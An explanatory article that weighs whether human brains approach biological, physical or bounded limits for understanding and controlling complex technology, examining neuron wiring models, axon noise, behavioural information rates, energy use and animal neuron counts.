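# Are human brains near the optimum for understanding and controlling complex technology?

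## What it would mean for human brains to be near the optimum

Researchers in biology, engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) have not settled how close human brains come to the best possible performance at understanding and controlling complex technology, such as power stations, aircraft, chemical plants and computer networks. Performance here means how well people design, run and repair these systems. Some researchers think evolution has left the brain little room for improvement, while others think there is enormous room.

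In the 1990s, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick concluded in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* that our species "may be near the pinnacle of achievable intelligence using current cellular carbon technology". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Carlsmith wrote that our abilities to plan, learn, explain and cooperate are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit".

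The two statements are mostly compatible. "Cellular carbon technology" means living cells, and Cochrane and colleagues asked how much better a brain could get if it still had to consist of neurons. Their model of signal speed, wiring, heat and blood supply left little room for improvement. In the same text they name the silicon computer as the brain's new competitor and expect its capability to keep growing. Carlsmith compares people with every thinking system that could exist, including artificial ones such as a warehouse-sized computer, which doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on about 20 watts as a brain does. The two sources do disagree about brains. Carlsmith counts "possible brains" among the systems that could do much better, and he takes the spread of ability among people and between species as a sign of this, whereas Cochrane and colleagues think a much better brain made of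 neurons is barely possible.

### Neurons, axons and white matter

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells using electrical pulses. Each pulse travels along a thin fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where the neuron passes the signal on, usually by releasing a chemical. Learning works largely by changing synapses. Carlsmith gives the usual round figures for a human brain of about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, with each neuron sending at most hundreds of pulses per second.

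The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, handles much of perception, language and planning. Most of the white matter, which consists mainly of long nerve fibres connecting distant regions, lies beneath it. A fatty coating gives these fibres their white colour and, according to Cochrane and colleagues, makes pulses travel about ten times as fast as in a bare fibre of the same thickness. But long fibres take up space and use energy, and Wack (2026) argues in *Beyond scaling* that the space and energy white matter needs grow faster than the brain itself.

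### Four standards

Suppose a person has to multiply 4,738 by 6,912 with pencil and paper. The school method takes sixteen single-digit products and some additions, and the answer is 32,749,056. We can use this example to distinguish four things people mean by "the optimum".

The *task ceiling* is the best result any person or machine could achieve on the task, which here is the right answer. A careful twelve-year-old reaches it, and a supercomputer can't do better. The ceiling depends on the available information. If a coffee stain covers the last digit, ten answers remain possible, and no one can do better than guess among them. It also depends on how results are judged. If speed counts, the twelve-year-old is far below the ceiling.

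The *physical optimum* is the best performance any physical system, living or not, could reach. Nobody knows where it lies for multiplication, but an ordinary phone shows that it is far above human performance. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) write in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* that mobile calculators can perform calculations millions of times more complex than people can.

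The *biological optimum* is the best performance possible for a brain made of neurons and organized like a human one. One can imagine a brain with the same kinds of cells in the same layout, but somewhat larger or better wired, whose owner does the whole sum in her head in ten seconds. Researchers use physical models of neurons to try to answer questions like whether such a brain is possible.

The *bounded optimum* is the best possible use of a given amount of time, memory and computing power. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines it exactly, as the program that does best in a given environment out of all the programs a given machine can run. In the multiplication example, the machine is a brain with a small working memory, which means it can hold and work on only a little information at once. The school method suits that brain well because each step needs only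 two digits and a carry. Cleverer methods need only about nine single-digit products, but they add subtractions and intermediate results to keep track of, which would probably slow a person down. Psychologists have a similar idea called resource rationality. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes a resource-rational person as someone who weighs the expected benefit of a better decision against the effort of working it out.

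The standards come in a fixed order. Write $V(p,m)$ for the score that a machine $m$, which may be a brain, earns on a task with the method $p$. Let $h$ be a human brain, $p_h$ the method its owner actually uses, $N$ the set of possible brains built of neurons on the human plan, $P$ the set of all physically possible machines, and $C$ the task ceiling. With time and materials equal throughout,

$$V(p_h,h)\;\le\;\max_{p}V(p,h)\;\le\;\max_{m\in N,\;p}V(p,m)\;\le\;\max_{m\in P,\;p}V(p,m)\;\le\;C.$$

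From left to right, these are the actual human score, the bounded optimum, the biological optimum, the physical optimum and the task ceiling. Calling people near-optimal means claiming that their actual score is close to one of the other four. If people reach the task ceiling, all five are equal. If a machine outscores people, they fall short of the physical optimum, but this doesn't show whether they fall short of the biological one. If people score close to the bounded optimum, they use the brain they have well, but that brain may still be poorly suited to the task.

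Randomness limits how well anything can predict. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes an ideal system that predicts everything except what is random. He adds that people can't be superintelligent in this sense, but that follows from his wording, which requires a superintelligence to be superhuman. We would have to measure how far short of this ideal people fall when they predict, say, the behaviour of a boiler.

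### Measuring performance

Choosing the score $V$ is difficult because people who argue about intelligence often have different scores in mind. Korteling and colleagues define intelligence as "the capacity to realize complex goals". This definition doesn't favour human ways of thinking, and it fits technology well, since keeping a power station running is a complex goal. But it yields no number until someone specifies the goals and how to measure success. Korteling and colleagues make this point themselves, noting that people look highly intelligent next to other animals but may score very low on a scale from zero to what is physically possible.

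Cochrane and colleagues model how much stored memory a brain can compare with its present situation per second, and how fast it takes in new information. They deliberately leave out whether the brain uses clever methods, which is convenient for a physical model. But a lot of engineering skill consists of such methods, so applying their result to engineering requires an extra argument.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence differently, as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a set of tests that grew out of his work, rests on this definition. Chollet believes people are already close to the best possible efficiency. He calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in a post that the blogger Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet thinks that, past a certain point,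 improving intelligence is like making an almost round ball rounder.

Towell accepts that human brains are near the optimum for learning from few examples, but not for problems in which hundreds of variables interact at once. He argues that a person who can relate only about seven things at a time will miss patterns that don't show up in any group of seven. He also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a method that is best on every possible problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which look like noise and never come up in practice, so it can't show that people are bad at engineering. It does mean that "near-optimal" is meaningless until someone specifies the class of problems.

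Even with an agreed measure, "near" depends on the scale. Walsh (2016) raised this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* about forecasts of exponential growth in machine intelligence, because the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a machine solves a thousand problems while a person solves one, the person scores 0.1% of the machine's total on an ordinary scale and is three factors of ten below it on a logarithmic one. It is safer to give the gap in the task's own units, such as minutes, wrong diagnoses or megawatts lost.

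### Understanding, control and complex technical systems

Understanding a system means having a model that explains it and predicts what it will do when something changes. Controlling a system means acting on it so that it reaches or stays in a desired state. People can do either without the other. Astronomers understand eclipses but can't control them, and most drivers can control a car without being able to explain its gearbox. Towell gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can check and use its predictions, although he says no human can follow the reasoning behind them.

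A brain could be near the optimum for controlling complex technology and far from it for understanding it, or the reverse. Cochrane and colleagues treat the brain as a control system and judge it by how quickly it processes a signal. That speed matters much more to an operator in an emergency than to an engineer who spends a month finding out why a turbine blade cracked. The engineer is more likely to run into a problem that quick reactions don't solve, which Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his co-author Greaves called the complexity brake. In their account, which Walsh discusses, the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it.

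A *complex technical system* is a built system with many interacting parts, delays, feedback and states that nobody can see directly. A coal-fired power station has all of these. Burning coal heats water in a boiler, the steam drives a turbine, the turbine turns a generator, and pumps return the condensed water to the boiler. When an operator adds fuel, minutes may pass before the steam output catches up. Meanwhile, automatic controllers respond by adjusting pumps and valves, which changes the readings the operator will act on next.

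The operator can't see the water inside the boiler drum, the vessel where steam separates from water, and has to infer how much there is from a level gauge. But the level can rise while the boiler is losing water. When demand for steam suddenly increases, the pressure in the drum falls and the steam bubbles in the water swell, which pushes the level up. An operator who responds by cutting the water supply makes the boiler lose water faster.

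Each of these effects is easy enough to grasp alone, but their number and timing make them hard to grasp together. A hundred parts have 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairwise interactions, and even if most of them don't matter, somebody has to know which do. Korteling and colleagues estimate the capacity of working memory at 10 to 50 bits per second, while Cochrane and colleagues estimate 100 million bits per second for the eyes. Both numbers are rough, but the bottleneck is plainly deliberate thinking.

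People rarely deal with complex technology using their brains alone. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 6,912 in their heads, but it is trivial with a calculator. *Time-Based Binding as a Solution to and a Limitation for Flexible Cognition* gives the everyday example of a shopper who hears a long grocery list once and then has to remember it in the supermarket without paper. A claim about human limits therefore has to specify which tools and collaborators people have. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is inherently collective, which would make the individual brain the wrong thing to measure. Carlsmith thinks that groups with technology still depend centrally on their members' brains. Towell adds that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to relate them to each other a few at a time.

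### What each kind of evidence could show

Physical models of the brain and comparisons with other animals both bear on the biological optimum. For the models, researchers use the speed of axons, the space that fibres take up and the supply of energy to calculate how much more a brain made of neurons could process. The result is a quantity such as signals per second, which they still have to connect with skill at engineering. If an animal outperforms people at some ability, the human brain isn't the best that neurons can do at that ability, although it might still be the best that a brain built on the human plan can do.

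Evolutionary reasoning could give us reason to expect a well-tuned brain and could indicate what evolution tuned it for, but it can't show by itself that the brain is well tuned. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolving a resource-rational mind is an intractable problem, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow too fast with the problem's size for any realistic process to solve it in general. Evolution may well have found good solutions but not the best one.

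Mathematics can establish a ceiling on how well any brain or machine can do a task. Some problems, for example, have no general solution procedure, and Walsh points out that no increase in performance will change that. If the ceiling on a task were just above the human score, no brain or machine could do much better than people. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to the limits of intelligence, and little reason to think that the limits are far above them, so researchers have to work out the ceiling for each task separately.

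In experiments with simulated systems, and in games whose best play is known, researchers can compute the best possible score and measure exactly how far people fall short of it. Games can also test the bounded optimum. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* used a chess engine to estimate how much a player would gain by thinking longer about a move. Players tended to think longer when the estimated gain was larger. This is evidence that people use their limited minds sensibly, but it doesn't show how good their moves were.

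The historical record of real technology covers situations with higher stakes and more complexity than laboratory experiments. But nobody can rerun an accident with a more capable person in control, and a failure may be due more to money or haste than to the limits of anyone's brain. Studies of teams and tools can show whether the limits psychologists measure in individuals persist when people write things down and divide the work.

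AI systems offer the most direct test of the physical optimum, but they can only show that people fall short of it. A system that runs a plant better than the best people do, under the same conditions, would prove this for that job but not for any other. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whose argument appears in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, see "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. A system's failure at the plant would not prove that people are at the optimum, because a better system may follow.

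## Calculations of how much a brain made of neurons could process

The claim that people are near the biological optimum rests largely on two calculations. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick calculated how much faster signals could cross a bigger brain, and put the best size at about twice the present volume. Michel Hofman of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience calculated how much of a bigger brain would consist of wiring, and in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) he put the best size at two to three times the present volume. They call people near-optimal because they think a brain of the best size would do only slightly better.

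### Thicker fibres in a bigger brain

A brain can compare the present situation with everything it remembers only if a signal can reach every synapse. In the model of Cochrane and colleagues, the time a signal takes to cross the brain therefore limits how many comparisons the brain can make per second. The modelled brain is about 10 cm across, and its white-matter fibres carry pulses at about 10 metres per second, so a signal crosses it in 10 milliseconds.

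Thicker axons conduct pulses faster. A pulse advances because current flows ahead of it inside the axon and triggers the next stretch of membrane, and in a thicker axon the current gets further before it leaks out. But thicker axons also take up more room, which makes the brain wider, so pulses have further to travel.

In Cochrane and colleagues' main calculation, the volume of the fibres has to quadruple for pulses to travel twice as fast. If the whole brain grows in proportion, its width increases by a factor of the cube root of four, about 1.59. Pulses then cross the brain in 1.59/2 = 0.79 of the original time, so it makes about 1.26 times as many comparisons per second. Cochrane and colleagues therefore say that quadrupling the brain's volume improves intelligence by only 25%. The same rule gives 12% for a doubling.

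Blood vessels reduce the gain because they take up space that fibres could use. In the model, the vessels branch like a tree, and a larger brain needs extra trunks to reach the middle. Cochrane and colleagues derive that the vessels' share of the volume, about 7% now, doubles whenever the brain's *radius* doubles, which makes its volume eight times larger. When they correct the 25%, however, they double the share whenever the brain's "size" doubles, and they seem to mean volume. The table compares the results of both versions with the published figures.

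| Change in comparisons per second | Volume ×2 | Volume ×4 | Volume ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for blood vessels | +12% | +26% | +41% |
| Vessel share doubles with radius | +11% | +23% | +36% |
| Vessel share doubles with volume | +8% | +11% | −3% |
| Figures from Cochrane and colleagues | +15% | +15% | −12% |

The published figures match neither version. The 15% given for a doubling is more than the speed rule allows even without blood vessels. Under the vessel rule derived in the paper, processing capacity would still be increasing with size at eight times the volume.

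The speed rule has problems too. Elsewhere in the same text, Cochrane and colleagues say that an axon must become four times as wide, with sixteen times the cross-section, to conduct twice as fast. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) gives a similar rule from the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, in which doubling an axon's width adds about 40% to its speed and doubles its energy use. On this rule, signals would take 12% longer to cross the quadrupled brain than they do now. Both versions of the calculation also leave out that fibres in a wider brain are longer and fill more of the new space. Counting the extra length cancels the gain even under the favourable rule. The 25% figure is therefore unreliable, but the point behind it, that thickening the fibres is a poor way to speed up a brain, holds up well.

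### How many connections are best

Cochrane and colleagues also explain why a neuron should have thousands of connections rather than two or billions. Each synapse delays a signal by about 2 milliseconds. If every neuron connects to $I$ others, a signal can reach any of $M$ neurons in about $\log M/\log I$ steps. More connections per neuron therefore reduce the delay, but they also make the brain bulkier.

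They take $M = 10^{15}$. With two connections per element, a signal needs 50 steps and spends 100 milliseconds at synapses. If every element connected directly to every other, one step would be enough, but the brain would be 100 metres across and a signal would need ten seconds to cross it. With 10,000 connections per element, their figure for a human brain, a signal needs four steps and spends roughly 10 milliseconds at synapses, about as long as it spends travelling. They regard this match as a sign that the design is optimal.

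Equal delays don't guarantee the shortest total, though. With their figures, and with volume proportional to the number of connections, the total time in milliseconds is

$$T(I)=2\cdot\frac{15}{\log_{10} I}+10\left(\frac{I}{10^4}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This comes to 17.5 milliseconds for 10,000 connections, 14.6 for 1,000 and 17.2 for 100. The best value is therefore near 1,000 connections, where a signal takes about a sixth less time than in the model's human brain. The total changes little across a hundredfold range of connectivity. Cochrane and colleagues found a similar plateau when they varied connectivity and fibre speed together, and they point out that it makes their conclusions less sensitive to errors in the inputs. It also means that a brain could be near the optimum without evolution having tuned it very finely.

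Hofman reports Cochrane and colleagues' result as a human brain "20–30% below the optimal", with the optimum at about twice the current volume. The original paper does say this, but its closing section puts the brain within 10–20% of its absolute maximum, beyond which anatomical or mental defects would set in. Cochrane and colleagues don't explain how the two figures fit together. Perhaps the smaller one allows for side effects such as the shock a heavier brain would suffer when the head stops suddenly. A brain 20–30% below the optimum could improve by 25–43%, and one 10–20% below it by 11–25%.

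Hofman's summary also omits a qualification when it says that any further enhancement would require simultaneous improvements in neural organization, signal processing and thermodynamics. Cochrane and colleagues say something similar about a *tenfold* improvement. By their numbers, a gain of about a quarter would not require improving all three at once.

### Heat and energy

A larger brain produces more heat, and the skull insulates it well. Cochrane and colleagues assume that today's brain produces 50 watts, more than the usual figure of 20 or Hofman's 15. Even so, they find that blood could carry the heat away until the brain was at least ten times as wide as it is now. The blood vessels would become a problem sooner, because they would fill half the skull once the brain was eight times as wide. It would then have about 250 times its present working volume.

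Hofman agrees that heat and blood supply aren't the main obstacle. He writes that they are unlikely to constrain the brain until it reaches ten times its present "size". That word is easy to misread, because a brain ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume.

Supplying a brain with energy is harder than cooling it. According to Scientific American, the human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the energy a resting body spends, or 65% in newborns. In the cortex, communication accounts for 80% of the energy. An animal could support a larger brain by eating more, so energy doesn't set a fixed limit on brain size, but every long fibre adds to the energy the brain needs.

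### Why wiring outgrows the rest of the brain

Hofman starts from a problem of counting. If each of $U$ processing units sends a separate fibre to every other unit, the number of fibres is

$$C=U(U-1).$$

Ten units need 90 fibres, twenty need 380 and a thousand need 999,000. Doubling the units roughly quadruples the wiring.

The cortex groups its neurons into modules instead of connecting every neuron to every other. Hofman estimates that each human module connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from any module to any other in about two steps. Folding the cortex brings distant parts closer together and shortens the fibres. These arrangements slow the growth of wiring as brains get larger but don't stop it, because a larger brain still has longer distances to cover, and some of its long fibres have to be thicker to keep delays down.

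Measurements of monkeys, apes and people show that white matter takes up a larger share of larger brains. Grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and local connections, grows as the 0.985 power of brain volume and white matter as the 1.241 power, so doubling brain volume multiplies grey matter by 1.98 and white matter by 2.36. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in people. Hofman expects it to make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

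To find a limit, Hofman subtracts both kinds of cortical tissue from the whole brain. What remains is the subcortical volume, which includes the cerebellum and the brain stem:

$$S(V)=V-aV^{0.985}-bV^{1.241}.$$

Setting $a = 0.503$ and $b = 0.063$ reproduces his main results. The table gives rounded volumes in cubic centimetres.

| Whole brain | Cortical grey matter | White matter | Subcortical volume |
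|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (human) | 630 | 505 | 265 |
| 2,800 | 1,250 | 1,195 | 355 |
| 3,575 | 1,590 | 1,620 | 365 |
| 5,000 | 2,215 | 2,450 | 335 |
| 8,750 | 3,840 | 4,910 | 0 |

As the brain grows, the subcortical volume rises at first, peaking when the whole brain reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex and its wiring grow by more than the whole brain does, so the subcortical volume shrinks. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring fill the entire brain. Hofman interprets the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity and rounds it to 3,500.

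He adds that modern humans are "at about two-third of that maximum". This refers to our subcortical volume as a share of its peak value of 366 cubic centimetres, not to our intelligence as a share of the greatest possible. The equation above gives a little over 70%. Our whole-brain volume is only 39% of the critical size.

The weak step is inferring processing power from volume. Hofman argues that a very large brain would integrate information less well, partly because signals would take longer to travel. That is plausible, but the equation includes only volumes, not signal delays or integration. The volume of cortical grey matter keeps rising past the supposed maximum. In a brain of 5,000 cubic centimetres, it is three and a half times that of a human brain, while subcortical volume is less than a tenth below its peak. To conclude that such a brain would perform worse, one would have to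 show that the lost subcortical tissue matters more than the added cortex.

The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the largest primate brain in the data is our own and the peak is at two and a half times its volume. Hofman gives the white-matter exponent a margin of ±0.020. With the human volumes held fixed, that margin alone moves the peak between roughly 3,100 and 4,200 cubic centimetres. He also cites a lower estimate by Prothero and Sundsten, who calculated that the total area through which nerve fibres can enter the folds of the cortex peaks at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres.

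### Noise in very thin axons

If a brain can't gain much by growing, it might gain from smaller parts. Thinner axons would let neurons pack more closely and shorten the distances between them. The obstacle is the ion channels, proteins that produce the electrical pulse by opening to let charged atoms through the cell membrane. Heat makes these channels open and close at random. A thick axon has so many channels that the random openings average out, but in a very thin one a few can start a false pulse.

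Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated pulses travelling along axons, modelling each ion channel individually. They gave a model axon the same stimulus repeatedly, so that only the random behaviour of the channels could cause differences between trials. In an axon 0.2 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), false pulses appeared about once per second. Over 2 millimetres, the timing error grew from 0.38 to about 0.6 milliseconds, and the information per pulse fell from 3.5 to 2.6 bits. Few pulses failed altogether. Below a width of 0.08–0.1 micrometres, false pulses were frequent enough to make communication impossible, while axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

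Laughlin told Scientific American that axons in the cortex's grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit", and that axons become impossibly noisy at widths of 0.15–0.2 micrometres, compared with about 0.1 in the paper. The difference matters because the local branches of an important class of cortical neurons average 0.3 micrometres. Their cross-section could in principle shrink ninefold if the limit is 0.1 micrometres, but only a little more than twofold if it is 0.2.

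Packing in more channels would reduce the noise, but *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* explains that halving the relative noise takes four times as many channels, and the neuron then needs more pumps and energy to support them. Energy also limits how small other parts of a neuron can be. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that very small compartments have no room for the mitochondria needed to power their pulses.

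This is the firmest of the limits discussed so far, because it comes from how the channels work rather than from a choice about how to enlarge a brain. But it applies to the brain's components, and Laughlin doubts that brain function as a whole has a hard limit. He expects diminishing returns instead.

### What a better design could change

Both models keep the design of the brain constant. Hofman acknowledges that new structures might evolve or that existing areas might become more specialised, and claims only that the existing body plan offers no path of gradual improvement. But the rules by which brains grow have changed before. According to Scientific American, Jon Kaas of Vanderbilt University and his colleagues found that cortical neurons are hardly any bigger in primates with larger brains, unlike in most other mammals. Extrapolating from rodents would therefore have set the limit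 for primates far too low.

Which brain regions connect to each other may also matter. Edward Bullmore of the University of Cambridge and his collaborators compared 29 healthy people and found that those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. The sample was small, and the direct communication may not have caused the better memory. Neither model can represent such a difference, because both describe wiring only by its amount, thickness and average connectivity.

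Another reason Cochrane and colleagues get a small gain is that they use all the new volume for thicker fibres. Suppose instead that a brain with four times the volume kept its fibres as thin as they are now and used the space for more synapses. The fibres would be 1.59 times as long, so there would be room for 4/1.59 ≈ 2.5 times as many of them, with their synapses. Signals would take 1.59 times as long to cross, so the brain would search about 60% more memory per second by the paper's own measure, before any correction for blood vessels.

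Hofman's model, like Cochrane's, leaves out the methods people use to solve problems. If one component in a chain of 1,000 has failed and blocks the signal, an engineer who tests them one by one from the start needs about 500 tests on average. An engineer who tests the middle of the chain, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on, needs ten. Their brains could be identical in size, wiring and speed. A 25% faster brain would save the first engineer a fifth of the time, while the better method cuts the number of tests by 98%. So even if both models were exactly right about neurons, people could still be far from the optimum at diagnosing machines because they haven't found the best method.

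### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) studied the brain's capacity by measuring what people do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

An expert typist can copy 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second. Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests help test whether finger speed is the limit, because competitors study the scrambled cube before they start solving it. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and one record-holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion memorised a shuffled deck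 of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits per second.

The figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and 30–50 for recognising objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured 3–4 bits per second for the mental processes that select what to attend to. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a mouse reached 4.8–6.4 bits per second. *The restless brain* cites an older estimate of 100 bits per second or less for conscious awareness.

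All of these rates are tiny compared with those of the senses. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10, as much as a person's entire behaviour. The senses therefore transmit about 100 million times as much information as behaviour does, a ratio they call possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science.

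Some critics think the measurement misses most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), accepts the result for conscious tasks but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits per second if each group has ten possible positions and is read ten times per second.

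That calculation treats every position of every joint as equally likely and independent of the rest, but real movements aren't like that. Someone who is walking repeats nearly the same movements with each step, so most of the readings carry little new information. Zheng and Meister would also leave out any variation that makes no difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of hitting a key slightly harder, which doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister apply similar reasoning to unconscious learning. When experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, the animals' visual system adapted, but the change in the range of angles they saw amounted to only about two bits. Sauerbrei's objection is still a good one for balance and skilled movement, where the brain continuously corrects many muscles and the corrections affect whether the person falls over.

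The rate limits how many separate decisions a person can carry out when controlling technology, not how hard those decisions can be. An operator who picks one of sixteen valves supplies four bits, whether by guessing or after an hour's analysis. No single operator could run a plant that requires a hundred independent yes-or-no decisions every second, but one might be able to run a plant that requires one very difficult decision a day.

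It is unclear whether a better brain made of neurons could escape this limit. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests in the same article that the limit may be impossible to get around with any amount of neural engineering, but he can't explain the limit either. Fibre speed and blood supply, the quantities in Cochrane's model, don't come close to explaining a factor of 100 million.

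### Nerve fibres and wires

All the limits above belong to neurons, and a machine can use something else. In a copper cable, signals travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light. Over the 10 cm of Cochrane's brain, the difference looks like this:

| Path | Speed | Time to cross 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Bare nerve fibre | 1 metre per second | 100 milliseconds |
| White-matter fibre | 10 metres per second | 10 milliseconds |
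| Copper cable | 200 million metres per second | 0.5 nanoseconds |

The cable is 20 million times as fast as the white-matter fibre. The gap is slightly smaller for the fastest fibres, which Hofman reports cross the neocortex of mammals in 1–5 milliseconds. The very fine wires on a chip are slower than a cable because of their electrical resistance, but a wire 100 times slower than the cable would still be 200,000 times as fast as the white-matter fibre.

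This changes the trade-off between speed and size. In the 10 milliseconds that a pulse needs to cross a brain, a signal in a cable covers 2,000 km. Cochrane and colleagues rejected a 100-metre brain because signals would take ten seconds to cross it, but through cables they would take half a microsecond. A machine's designers can therefore add parts without the delays that limit a brain. *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* (Kim and Kim, 2026) similarly contrasts the brain, which has to fit into a skull, with AI systems, to which engineers can add servers. Faster signals and more parts don't give a machine a good method, just as they don't give people one, but they remove the reasons Cochrane and Hofman give for expecting growth to stop being useful.

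The brain does much better on energy, using 20 watts, or about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. *Energy-efficient population coding constrains network size of a neuronal array system* repeats an estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second for mammalian brains. At 20 watts, each operation would use $2\times10^{-14}$ joules, although researchers don't agree on what counts as an operation in a brain.

Erasing a bit takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) puts this minimum at $2.97\times10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature, so 20 watts could erase at most $6.7\times10^{21}$ bits per second. Neurons use far more energy per bit. *Brain activity and cognition* gives a figure of about $5\times10^{-14}$ joules per bit for the visual system of blowflies, some 17 million times the minimum. A brain that approached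 the physical optimum for energy would have to be quite different from a collection of neurons.

*Brain activity and cognition* still describes neurons as much more efficient than modern computers, but this depends on what one counts. According to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, from 2013, digital circuits of the time used more than 100,000 $kT$ per bit. That is more than $4\times10^{-16}$ joules, which could be as little as a hundredth of the energy the blowfly uses per bit. The two kinds of bit aren't equivalent, because the fly's bit is information about the scene that remains despite the noise, and a chip may process a great many bits to extract one like it.

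So the brain probably uses little energy because it needs fewer steps, not because each step uses less energy. Kim and Kim give an example from the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help choose actions. In one part of the basal ganglia in monkeys, more than half of the value-coding neurons recorded signalled how rewarding an object was, whether the animal saw it or touched it. In Kim and Kim's illustration, 100 neurons, half of which respond to both senses, do work that would take 150 if each neuron handled only one sense. They point out that advanced AI is instead moving towards larger data centres and higher energy demand.

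A machine that draws 10 kilowatts uses as much power as 500 brains, so it is more efficient than a brain only if it does more thinking than 500 people. Efficiency matters a great deal in a battery-powered robot but hardly at all in a 600-megawatt power station, which could run two such machines on about 0.003% of its output.

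## Comparisons with the brains and abilities of other animals

Cochrane and Hofman started with a human brain and calculated what would happen if it grew. Other animals' brains are designed differently, and some hold far more neurons per gram than ours, so we can use them to check whether neurons can be arranged better than they are in people.

### Counting neurons

A brain has too many neurons to count one by one, and their density varies so much from place to place that scaling up from a thin slice can give a misleading total. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent solved this problem in 2005 by turning brains into liquid. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues describe the steps in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (2022). They grind a piece of preserved brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stain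 the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, count the nuclei in at least four drops of 10 microlitres each, and scale up to the whole volume. Then they add an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and check 500 nuclei to find what share belong to neurons.

Suppose 100 millilitres of soup contains 10,000 drops, with an average of 500 nuclei per drop. The soup then holds nuclei from 5 million cells. If the antibody marks 300 of the 500 nuclei checked, 3 million of those cells are neurons.

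| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion (predicted) | 6–7 billion (estimated) |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Large whale | 3.65 kg | 21 billion (predicted) | 6–11 billion (disputed) |

Most of the whole-brain figures come from Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). She predicted the chimpanzee's total from the weight of its brain, and the estimate for its cortex assumes that the cortex has 20–25% of the brain's neurons, as in most mammals. The whale's total assumes that whale brains gain neurons as slowly as rodent brains do as they get larger. The range for the whale's cortex is the one that *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives for whales and elephants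 together.

Even for humans, neuron counts are rough. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the total is uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others.

The elephant figures come from one adult male. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that 97.5% of its brain's neurons were in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement. They suspect that the elephant needs so many neurons there to control its trunk or to process very low-pitched sounds.

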